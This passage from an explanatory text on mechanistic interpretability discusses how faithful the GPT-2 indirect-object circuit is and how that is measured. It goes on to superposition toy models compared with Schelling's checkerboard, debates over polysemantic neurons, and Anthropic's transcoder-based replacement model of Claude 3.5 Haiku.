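When several interpretations still fit, researchers can assert what they have in common. The 24 interpretations of the XOR circuit assign different gates to its neurons, but they all rest on the same measured activations. For example, one neuron is least active when both inputs are 1 and most active when they differ, which is a fact about how the network actually works. Saying that this neuron computes "not both 1" is one way of simplifying that fact, and it remains a how-possibly account of the neuron's role until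 an intervention rules out the other interpretations.

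## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2: what a partial explanation leaves out

In the small logic networks, every competing explanation predicted all the outputs correctly. Explanations of language models usually account for only part of a behaviour, and researchers then have to work out what is missing. One of the most studied cases is a circuit in GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how the model finishes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct next word is the indirect object, "Mary".

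### From the repeated name to the answer

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP. In Wang and colleagues' account, 16 of the 144 heads complete the sentence in three steps:

1. Nine heads find the repeated name. At the second "John", some of them attend straight back to the first "John". Others get there indirectly, because an earlier head has marked the word after the first "John" as following that name.
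2. Four heads at the end of the sentence read this information from the second "John" and send a signal that makes later heads attend less to that name.
3. Three *name movers* attend to the name that is left and copy it to the output.

The circuit also includes ten heads that either stand in for the name movers or work against them, which makes 26 in all.

Wang and colleagues tested the steps separately. To check that the name movers copy names, they calculated what each one would output if it attended only to a single name. That name was among the five most likely next words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. To check the second step, they replaced the signal from the four heads with one from a sentence containing three different names. The name movers then attended more to "John".

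A language model gives each possible next word a score, called a logit. The difference between two words' logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Across 100,000 sentences, the correct name led the other name by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to being about 35 times as likely. Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside the circuit by replacing its output with its average output over similar sentences that used three different names. The lead fell by 0.46 to 3.10, which corresponds to being about 22 times as likely. The circuit therefore recovers 87% of the lead.

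The circuit contains 18% of the model's attention heads, but Wang and colleagues give a figure of 1.1%, because they count each head only at the positions in the sentence where it belongs to the circuit. Neither figure includes the MLPs, which they left running throughout. The model cannot do the task at all without the MLPs after the first layer, so the circuit explains what the attention heads contribute but not what the MLPs do.

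### Three tests for a circuit

Wang and colleagues also proposed three criteria for judging circuits. If F(M) is the average lead in the whole model and F(C) is the average lead in the circuit, they are:

- *Faithfulness*: the circuit performs about as well as the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- *Completeness*: the two still agree after we remove any set K of the circuit's heads from both, so |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is always small.
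- *Minimality*: every head matters, in that removing it changes the circuit's score, at least once certain other heads are gone.

The completeness criterion rules out circuits that omit backup mechanisms. If a model has two interchangeable mechanisms and the circuit includes only one, removing that one from both the circuit and the model makes the circuit fail, while the model works as before.

The indirect-object circuit passed the minimality test, although removing some heads changed the score by only about 1% of the model's lead for the correct name. The circuit also seemed complete when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or a whole class of them. But its 26 heads can form 67 million sets, and the researchers also searched for those whose removal would make the circuit and the model differ most. Removing the sets they found made the two leads differ by up to 3.09, almost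 as much as the intact model's entire lead.

Faithfulness alone would have favoured a worse explanation. A smaller circuit, without the heads that stand in for the name movers or oppose them, scored within 0.1 of the model, while the full circuit's score differed from the model's by 0.46. But removing random sets of heads was enough to show that the smaller circuit was incomplete.

A circuit can pass Wang and colleagues' minimality test and still contain parts it doesn't need. An example in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) includes a circuit whose three parts hold the values y, x and x. The circuit combines them with XOR, so the two copies of x cancel out and the output is y. Removing any one part makes the output wrong, so all three pass the test. But removing both copies of x together leaves the output unchanged.

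The circuit has become a reference case for automatic methods. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) trained a program to find circuits in GPT-2 small and judged the results partly by how many of the heads named in earlier studies they contained. Khadka measured faithfulness over all possible next words rather than two names. Instead of testing completeness, Khadka checked that the behaviour collapses without the circuit and that a random circuit of the same size does not produce it. The first check would expose a full backup outside the circuit, but neither would reveal parts that change the answer only occasionally.

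### The missing 13%

The backup heads show why it is hard to say what a circuit has left out. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the lead fell by only 5%, because other heads began copying the name instead. They added the eight most influential of these to the circuit. They suspect the backups result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it does not rely too heavily on any of them. The name movers would hardly count as difference-makers by a simple removal test, even though they do most of the copying when present.

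Two more heads lower the score of whichever name they attend to, which is usually the correct one. Wang and colleagues speculate that this reduces the penalty for confident mistakes during training. An account without these heads would not explain why the model is not more confident in "Mary".

Part of the 13% may also come from the ablation method. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, scored the same circuit in several other ways. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections between heads, but had ablated whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the connections outside the circuit, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the correct name more strongly than the whole model did. The score fell when they ignored the positions at which each head is supposed to work.

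The percentage that a circuit recovers depends even on the order of the arithmetic. Suppose the correct name leads by 4 in one sentence and by 0.5 in another in the full model, and by 3 and 1 in the circuit. If we average the leads before dividing, the circuit recovers 89%. If we calculate a percentage for each sentence, 75% and 200%, and then average them, it recovers 138%. Individual sentences do vary this much. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit matched the model on average but not in many single cases.

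Some of this variation may reflect real differences in mechanism. The circuit scores higher when the giver's name comes first, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) traced features instead of whole heads through one sentence with each name order. The results largely agreed with Wang and colleagues' account but showed subtle differences between the two orders.

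The choice of ablation also helps determine what a circuit is supposed to explain. Miller and colleagues write that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology." Replacing a head's output with zero removes everything the head contributes, including information that is the same in every sentence, such as the fact that the next word should be a name. Replacing it with an average keeps that information and removes only what distinguishes one sentence from another. A circuit found with zeros may therefore need to include the parts that make the model predict a name, while a circuit found with averages needs only the parts that determine which name.

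They demonstrate this with a tiny transformer built from a known program, which calculates the proportion of x's among the letters so far. One of its connections is needed only to carry each letter's position, which is the same for every text. If we replace the values on this connection with those from another text, nothing changes, so the connection seems irrelevant. If we set them to zero, the calculation fails. Both results are correct, and which circuit we should prefer depends on whether we want to explain how the transformer tracks position.

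### The omitted heads and the model's mistakes

In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the omitted heads are irrelevant detail by looking at the model's mistakes. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 sentences. With the omitted heads held at their averages, the circuit gave the same answer as the model in 99.5% of the cases the model got right, but in only 15% of those it got wrong. In the other 85%, the circuit gave the correct name, so it could not explain those mistakes.

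When GPT-2 makes a mistake, it tends to prefer the wrong answer only slightly, so a small disturbance could reverse the result. But the circuit still reproduced a smaller share of the mistakes when Zhang and colleagues compared them with correct answers that were equally close. The gap narrowed when the ablation used values from another sentence instead of averages, but the circuit then reproduced fewer of the correct answers. It reproduced 91% of them and 41% of the mistakes.

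Zhang and colleagues then put some of the missing heads back, a direct form of de-idealization. They added 63 head-position pairs and tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new sentences. It reproduced 75% of the model's 225 mistakes, up from 14%, while its agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same kind reproduced between 17% and 41% of the mistakes, so the circuit's larger size alone does not explain the improvement.

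One cause of the mistakes was the object in the sentence. When the researchers replaced the restored heads' information about the object, such as a bone, with information about a snack, the circuit returned to the correct name in 107 of the 137 newly reproduced mistakes. Much of this effect passed through the four heads that suppress the repeated name. Wang and colleagues' three steps leave out the object, so they cannot explain these mistakes.

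### Sentences with two repeated names

If the model removes repeated names and outputs the one that is left, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues used this idea to write difficult sentences by adding a remark such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and John's gift to Mary. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23% of these sentences, compared with less than 1% of the originals. An extra mention of John instead of Mary did not increase the error rate.

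Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit on similar sentences:

| Mentions before the answer | Lead in the whole model | Lead in the circuit | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary once, John twice | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| Mary twice, John twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| Mary three times, John twice | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

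The circuit did far better than the model on sentences where its supposed algorithm should have failed because both names were repeated. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. In the original sentences, only "John" is repeated, so the circuit keeps the path from the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition and cuts the paths from other words. In the new sentences, this also cuts the path from the second "Mary", so the circuit can detect only that "John" is repeated.

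When the researchers searched for circuits again using these sentences, they found the same heads and most of the same connections (92% overlap when Mary appeared twice and 85% when she appeared three times). The claim about which heads the model uses therefore held up better than the claim about what algorithm those heads carry out.

### Simplified transformers on new inputs

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues found a similar problem with another kind of simplification. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of 20 kinds of brackets, nested up to ten deep, and tested whether the networks could predict the right closing bracket, which requires finding the most recent bracket that is still open.

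Each network used 32 numbers per position to determine where its second attention head attended. Friedman and colleagues kept only the directions in which these numbers varied most. With four directions, the simplified network made the same predictions as the original almost 100% of the time on patterns of opening and closing brackets that had appeared in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network often made different predictions.

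The simplification kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but lost finer distinctions that the original needed for harder cases. A direction that accounts for little of the variation on familiar inputs can still make a difference on new ones.

Another simplification erred the other way. It made the head attend only to its top-ranked bracket instead of spreading its attention, and the simplified network matched the original closely on both familiar and new patterns. But when the brackets were nested more deeply than in training, it was slightly more accurate than the original, which got about 75% right. Matching the original on one kind of new input therefore did not guarantee matching it on another.

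Friedman and colleagues saw the same effect in larger transformers trained to predict the next character in Java programs. They simplified one head at a time. The worst case was predicting characters in words that had already appeared in the program. With one head simplified, the network agreed with the original on 75% of these characters in Java, but on as few as 61% in programming languages it had not seen.

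### Whether circuits carry over between tasks

If a circuit explains how a model does a task, we might expect the model to use it whenever it does that task and not when it does unrelated ones. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested both expectations in five newer models on six tasks, including the indirect-object task. When circuits were made of attention heads and whole MLPs, largely the same components recurred across examples of a task. But with one common discovery method, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but few of the neurons recurred across examples.

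The choice of discovery method affected the resulting circuit more than the choice of task did. Two methods applied to the same task produced circuits that shared 23% of their combined components. One of those methods, applied to two different tasks, produced circuits that shared 56%. This makes it risky to call the output of any one method "the" circuit for a task.

Circuits can still help predict generalization. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, proposed using the stability of a model's circuits to study how well it generalizes. de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, applied a related idea to individual problems. The 13 models they tested typically solved 87% of problems written in digits, such as "44 + 22", but only 36% when the problems were in English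 words, 18% in Spanish and 7% in Italian.

For each model, De Varda and colleagues found the 1% of neurons most important for problems written in digits. When these neurons contributed little to a problem written in words, the model almost always got it wrong. When they contributed a lot, the model was more likely to be right but still often failed. The neurons therefore seem to be necessary but not sufficient, which makes them more useful for predicting failure than success. The researchers acknowledge that they do not know what algorithm the neurons carry out, or when this relationship would stop holding.

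### Proving that a circuit agrees with the network

Instead of testing more examples, Hadad and colleagues prove that a circuit stays close to the network over a continuous range of inputs. For every input z within a chosen distance of a known example, they require that

‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ

where f_C(z) is the circuit's output, f_G(z) is the network's output and δ is the largest difference they will accept. They join the network and a copy of the circuit to the same input, then use a program called a verifier to prove that the two outputs can never differ by more than δ within the range.

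They tried this on small networks that process images. For a standard set of photographs, only 46.5% of the circuits found by testing samples stayed within the limit over the whole range. For three other sets of images, the share was between 9.5% and 27.6%. Every circuit found with the verifier stayed within the limit by construction, and these circuits were not much larger. For the photographs, they averaged 19 components instead of 16, but took about 50 minutes to find instead of a quarter of a second.

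Hadad and colleagues can also prove agreement for a range of replacement values in the ablated parts. This addresses one of Miller and colleagues' worries, since the result no longer depends on a single choice such as zero or the average. But verifiers cannot yet handle large language models, and the guarantee covers only the stated range. A proof for small changes to known images would not cover a new kind of image, just as tests on the original sentences did not cover sentences that repeat Mary's name.

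### What 87% supports

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should match each claim to the kind of evidence they have. Ablating parts of a model shows how doing so changes its behaviour, on average, for the inputs tested. Calling a set of parts "the mechanism" also implies that the behaviour depends on them and that no other set would do. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half could be read as stronger than the evidence. That count depended on how Joshi and colleagues interpreted verbs such as "encodes", so it is better evidence of unclear language than of false findings.

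By this standard, the 87% supports a claim about performance. On Wang and colleagues' sentences, with the MLPs running and the other heads held at their averages, the circuit preserves most of the correct name's average lead. This does not mean that we understand 87% of the mechanism, since the smaller circuit came within 3% of the model's lead but was a less complete account.

The best evidence for the three steps comes from separate tests of what the heads do. Those tests would support the finding that name movers copy names just as well if the circuit recovered only 60% of the lead. We can therefore accept that step as a how-actually explanation of part of the process without assuming that the remaining heads do nothing. For explaining the model's mistakes, the 15% of mistakes that the circuit reproduces is more relevant than the 87% of the lead that it recovers.

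## Superposition: a toy model and the networks it was meant to explain

Wang and colleagues' circuit describes one trained network, GPT-2 small. Researchers also learn about networks from *toy models*, which are too simple to describe any network that people use. The best-known toy model shows how a network could store more features than it has neurons. Many researchers treated this as a fact about language models and built their methods on it. In October 2026, one of the people who had supplied the early evidence for it concluded that he had misread that evidence.

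Philosophers of economics had already argued for years about what a model with no particular target can explain. Their usual example is a model of segregated neighbourhoods.

### Schelling's checkerboard

In the 1970s the economist Thomas Schelling used coins on a chessboard to represent residents of two groups. Residents have up to eight neighbours each and want more than a third of them to belong to their own group. Dissatisfied residents move to empty squares that meet this condition.

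If the two groups alternate like the colours of the board, a resident in the middle has four neighbours from each group, and everyone is satisfied. Now suppose some residents are removed at random, and one of those remaining loses two neighbours from their own group. Only two of that resident's six remaining neighbours are now from the same group. Exactly a third is not enough, so the resident moves. The move leaves others in the group with one fewer neighbour like themselves, and may give someone at the new location too many neighbours from the other group. They move in turn. The board usually ends up divided into large blocks, although everyone would have accepted the mixed pattern.

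The board does not represent any particular city, and it contains no landlords, banks or discriminatory laws. Till Grüne-Yanoff argues that we can learn from it even if it resembles no real city, because it gives us a reason to doubt that segregation requires strong prejudice. Petri Ylikoski and Emrah Aydinonat emphasize the whole family of such models more, with their different boards, preferences and rules for moving. These models give researchers more possible explanations to check against a city, and show which changes would prevent the result.

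Philippe Verreault-Julien holds that a how-possibly explanation is a claim of the form "possibly, p because q", and that a model is only evidence for such a claim. That evidence may be weak, since something that happens among coins might be impossible among people who can't afford to move. On any of these views, showing that mild preferences actually segregated a particular city would take evidence from that city.

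### Five features in two numbers

InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, has a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron *polysemantic* if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic studied a possible cause called *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap.

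Their toy model takes a list x of n features, compresses it into a shorter list h of m numbers, and tries to restore the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a table of weights, and each of its columns is the direction of one feature. Wᵀ applies the same weights in reverse, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W and b to make x′ as close as possible to x. The product WᵀW contains the overlap between every pair of directions. Two directions at right angles have zero overlap, so their features don't interfere with each other.

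With two numbers, only two directions can be at right angles. But the model can store five features by pointing their directions at the corners of a pentagon, 72° apart. Neighbouring directions then overlap by cos 72°, or about 0.31, and the others by cos 144°, or about −0.81. If only feature 1 is present, with a value of 1, the five totals are:

1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31

ReLU sets the negative totals to zero. The two totals of 0.31 are *interference*, positive values for features that are absent from the input. Adding a negative constant to each total before ReLU removes these too. It also lowers the total for feature 1, but longer directions offset this. With directions of length about 1.20 and a constant of about −0.45, the output is exactly 1, 0, 0, 0, 0.

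The method fails when several features occur together. If features 1 and 3 are both present, their directions partly cancel, and their sum points towards feature 2. The model then outputs 0, 0.45, 0, 0, 0, with zeros for both features that are present and a positive value for one that is absent.

Superposition is therefore useful only if features are *sparse*, meaning that each is usually absent. We can compare the pentagon with a model that stores two features perfectly and always gives the other three their average value. For independent and equally important features that are either 0 or 1, the average total squared errors are:

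| Chance that each feature is present | Two features stored perfectly | Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.51 |
| 10% | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.030 | 0.0013 |

The Anthropic researchers found the same pattern when they trained such models. When the features were always present, the model kept the two most important and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it learned the pentagon. Larger networks have far more room for this, because two random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.03.

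### What the toy model left open

The toy model proved that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, and that ordinary training can produce this arrangement. Like Schelling's board, it refutes a claim of impossibility, in this case the claim that a network cannot represent a feature without giving it its own neuron.

But the researchers decided in advance what the features were, how many there were and how often each occurred. Nobody has such a list for a language model. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, note that most work on superposition has used idealized features that are sparse and uncorrelated. In real text, features often occur together, as words about hospitals and words about illness do. In the pentagon, the damage depends on which features occur together. Features 1 and 3 erase each other when both are present,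 while neighbours such as 1 and 2 are both recovered, at an exaggerated strength of 1.45.

The model also only had to store and recover features, whereas a network has to compute with them. A later toy model appeared to compute 100 functions with only 50 neurons, which suggested that networks can also compute in superposition. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced the apparent gain to an accident in the set-up that mixed the inputs into the target answers. The gain grew with the amount of mixing and vanished without it. Researchers can therefore misinterpret even a toy model, although in this case its small size made the mistake easy to find.

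### From a possibility to a method

The toy model soon became the standard explanation of polysemantic neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, written for a general audience, uses it to explain why a single neuron responds to both cats and cars. Specialists also treated superposition as established. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) attributes the remarkable performance of neural networks to superposition.

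If networks store features in superposition, researchers have to separate the features before they can study them. The usual tool is a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites a list of activations as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, then reconstructs the original from it. Each entry in the longer list is a candidate feature. According to *Methodological disaster zone*, the tool assumes that networks store at least some features as potentially overlapping directions. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to extract many interpretable features from a single-layer transformer.

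This success was weaker evidence for superposition than it seemed, because a sparse autoencoder is designed to return a long list of sparse features. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* measures the amount of superposition from an autoencoder's output, so the measurement depends on the assumption that the autoencoder found the network's own features.

Polysemantic neurons don't establish superposition either. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* (2024) describes several other ways they can arise. In the simplest, the features lie at right angles but not along the neurons. Suppose a network has two neurons and two features. One feature raises the activation of both neurons, and the other raises the first neuron's activation and lowers the second's. Both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't outnumber the neurons or interfere with each other.

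By early 2026 there was also evidence that the extra step might be unnecessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with features from sparse autoencoders.

### Cammarata rereads the evidence

Nick Cammarata helped find the circuit that introduced many researchers to superposition. In InceptionV1, he and Chris Olah saw a car feature spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature among unrelated neurons so that later neurons could recover it from the combination.

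In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. He sees the circuit as ordinary generalization and composition, and knows of no other published circuit with the right shape. He explains the cat-and-car neuron similarly. According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, he thinks it responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

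InceptionV1's last layer had seemed the hardest to read, with almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata blames faults in the network's design that made the later layers overflow. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn. In the new version, he finds 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret.

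The retrained network is a stand-in for the original. It shows that a network of this size can classify these images without mixing unrelated things, but not why the original's neurons looked mixed. Retraining the original design gives better evidence about that. When Cammarata followed the neurons that were hardest to interpret through training, he saw them begin responding to closely related things as well.

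He calls this pattern *recursive generalization* and compares it to a branch that sprouts smaller branches. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy". It later detected "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The neuron's history connects these responses, though someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic.

Cammarata also reports preliminary audits of Alibaba's language model Qwen3-32B. Each neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he judges each sign, or *pole*, separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an automated study that he had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

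These percentages depend on what counts as one job, as Cammarata says. One neuron responds to the *Titanic*, and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and whether that is one job or three is partly a choice. A determined reader can also connect almost any two things in enough steps, so the growth of a neuron during training is better evidence than a connection noticed afterwards.

### Testing neurons by what they do

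Goodfire followed the essay with a more technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It examined a newer Qwen model with a *mixture of experts*, in which a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of many blocks of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen blocks to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of what these neurons contribute to average performance therefore comes from their strongest responses, which are also the easiest to describe.

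Tigges and colleagues then wrote a short description of each neuron they tested. Given the description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, but this test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. Two harder tests support the descriptions better. Simulating a neuron from its description, in the range where it responds strongly, repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing it. The descriptions also made it possible to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. They still found some neurons that are genuinely polysemantic.

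inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on the loss to 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Someone who wanted to explain one prediction of the largest Gemma model neuron by neuron would still face a very long explanation, even if every neuron had a clear job. In two other models, much of the apparent selectivity of the experts' neurons came from the router, which had already sorted similar tokens together. inneratom-ai has not yet checked whether this also happens in the model that Goodfire tested.

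A neuron can seem simpler when we look at its outputs rather than its inputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 that responds to questions about a password-cracking program and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the model more likely to answer "John" (the program is John the Ripper). Across the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represent related concepts.

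### What the critics dispute

Cammarata's essay drew enthusiastic reactions, but *Media Monitor* also reports three objections. Chris Potts, of Stanford University, considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. His criticism is fair for the essay's boldest generalizations, and Cammarata himself presents the essay as a working hypothesis. But Potts gives too little weight to the reread circuit and the retrained networks, which other researchers can check.

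Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the most capable models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. He and Cammarata are partly measuring different things. Describing each neuron does not explain how the neurons work together. In ARC's network of 16 neurons, researchers could say roughly what five of the neurons store but could not explain the network's accuracy. The figure of 90% counts neurons that a person can describe, which is a poor measure of how much of the network's behaviour anyone can explain.

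Nanda finds the work interesting but does not think it changes the big picture of interpretability much. His team at Google DeepMind had already moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, so clearer neurons matter less to its plans than they would to someone still pursuing that goal. Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken his claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

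### The neurons and the residual stream

A transformer could use superposition in some places and not in others. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects it in the residual stream, the shared channel between components, but not in the MLP neurons. Her claim is about well-trained networks close to full capacity, since a network with spare capacity doesn't need to compress anything.

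Linsefors thinks that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. The need for superposition is also greater in the stream. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 layers, and all 36,864 write to a stream of 768 numbers. Even if every neuron had exactly one job, their outputs could not all be at right angles. She also points out that a method for splitting a network's weights into working parts found fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are neurons. This is weaker evidence, because the method may have missed some parts.

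The structure of the toy model fits her view. Its compressed list h is a weighted sum of the features, like the residual stream, and the model applies ReLU only after expanding the list again. An MLP neuron, by contrast, applies a non-linear function to the weighted sum of its own inputs, which makes individual neurons more natural units than individual numbers in the stream. So the toy model may be a reasonable stand-in for the stream even if it is a poor one for the neurons it became famous for explaining.

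Compression in the stream would still complicate an explanation. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, point out that even perfectly separated features have to pass through the stream, so the weights can appear to connect two features that never occur together, or whose connection does nothing useful. Someone reading the weights could mistake such a connection for part of a mechanism.

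Even for the stream, the toy model may be too simple. In the toy model, a feature is a direction, and moving further along it means more of the same feature. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single direction that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Two other directions each produced one task, but their sum produced an unrelated third. These results show that we can't assume a direction has one meaning at every strength, though the interventions are artificial and so don't establish that the language model normally stores features this way.

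### Observations that would decide

Superposition and recursive generalization make different predictions about neurons:

| Test | Superposition | Recursive generalization |
|---|---|---|
| Train again from new random weights | Different unrelated things share neurons | Things that share a neuron are related every time |
| Train a smaller network | Neurons combine more unrelated things | Neurons cover broader categories |
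| Follow a neuron through training | Unrelated responses can appear separately | New responses branch off from existing ones |
| Look for later neurons that read a combination | Some recover a feature that no single neuron represents | None need to |

Cammarata has tried the second test on image models that differ in size by a factor of 300. In the smaller models, a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, while in the larger ones separate neurons responded to specific kinds. This is evidence against superposition in those networks, but they classify images, which is a much narrower task than predicting text.

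The last test is the most direct, because superposition helps a network only if the network can recover the stored features. Researchers could take a feature that seems to be spread over unrelated neurons, remove its contribution from all of them, and see whether the network can no longer use the feature. They would also have to show that no single neuron carries the feature by itself. One well-documented case in the MLP of a language model would show that superposition occurs there, but restoring superposition as the usual explanation of polysemantic neurons would take many more.

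To test the figure of 90%, researchers need raters who do not know which answer supports which theory. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study of this claim. A useful control would be to mix the strongest responses of two randomly chosen neurons and ask the same raters whether the responses belong together. If the raters often found a connection in these mixtures, the connections they found in real neurons would be weak evidence that those neurons group related things. If they rarely did, most neurons in such models do group related things, and the toy model would be the wrong explanation for them.

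## Replacement models of Claude 3.5 Haiku: explaining one system by studying another

The toy model of superposition does not resemble any particular network, but in 2025 researchers at Anthropic built an imitation of one: Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model the company had released in October 2024. They believed that Haiku's neurons mix unrelated features, partly because of superposition, so they gave the imitation parts that are easier to interpret and traced how those parts produce an answer. An explanation of the imitation may not explain Haiku. Physicists face the same difficulty when they study an imaginary system in place of a real one.

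### What a second system brings with it

Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, considers an object that falls from rest through a medium with weak resistance. If g is the acceleration due to gravity and k measures the resistance, its speed after t seconds is:

v = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + …

Early in the object's fall, the first term is nearly right. With g = 9.8 and k = 0.1, the object moves at 4.78 metres per second after half a second, and gt gives 4.90. As a statement about this object, "v = gt" is an approximation with an error of 2.5%. But the same formula is exactly true of a second object falling in a vacuum. If we reason about that object instead, it becomes a stand-in for the first, which Norton calls an idealization. Some of the second object's other properties are badly wrong for the first, since it speeds up forever, whereas the real object never exceeds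 g/k, or 98 metres per second.

We can always turn an idealization back into an approximation by discarding the second system and keeping the inexact description. Norton's main point is that turning an approximation into an idealization can fail, because the second system may not exist or may have the wrong properties. For example, as a sphere grows, the ratio of its surface area to its volume, 3/r, approaches zero. But an infinite sphere with a ratio of zero cannot exist, because every point of a sphere is a finite distance from its centre.

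Even when a limit system exists, it can mislead. If we stretch a sphere of radius 1 into an ever longer ellipsoid, its shape approaches an infinite cylinder, but its ratio of surface area to volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36, while the cylinder's ratio is 2. Using the cylinder to estimate the ratio for a very long ellipsoid would therefore give an answer about 15% too low. If we instead lengthen the sphere into a capsule with straight sides, the limit is the same cylinder and the ratio does approach 2.

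Norton finds similar trouble in physics. An infinite chain of masses and springs can start moving from rest with nothing to set it off, which no finite chain can do. He therefore advises physicists to use the values that finite systems approach as they grow, without assuming an infinite system that has those values. By this standard, the integral that Yip and colleagues used for modular addition is an approximation, because it gives the value that the neurons' sum approaches and doesn't require a network with infinitely many neurons.

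Norton also allows real objects as stand-ins. A clay brick can stand in for a wooden block if we want to know how the block stacks, but not if we want to know whether the block floats. Haiku's replacement model is a real object, so the difficulty is finding out which of its properties Haiku shares.

### Replacing the MLP layers

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, call the imitation a *replacement model*. It keeps the original's attention heads and substitutes a *cross-layer transcoder* for all its MLPs. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder takes the input to an MLP and predicts the output, so it can take over the MLP's part of the calculation. It works as follows:

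1. At each layer, the transcoder reads the residual stream and calculates a total for each of its features. Totals below a threshold become zero, which leaves only a few features active.
2. Each active feature adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the predicted MLP output at its own layer and at every later layer.
3. The sum of these contributions at a layer replaces the output of the MLP there.

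In symbols, the predicted output at layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_(k→ℓ) a_k, summed over layers k up to ℓ

where a_k lists the activations of the features at layer k and W_(k→ℓ) contains the weights they use to write to layer ℓ. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and real outputs, and adds a penalty for active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, with about 235 active on an average token.

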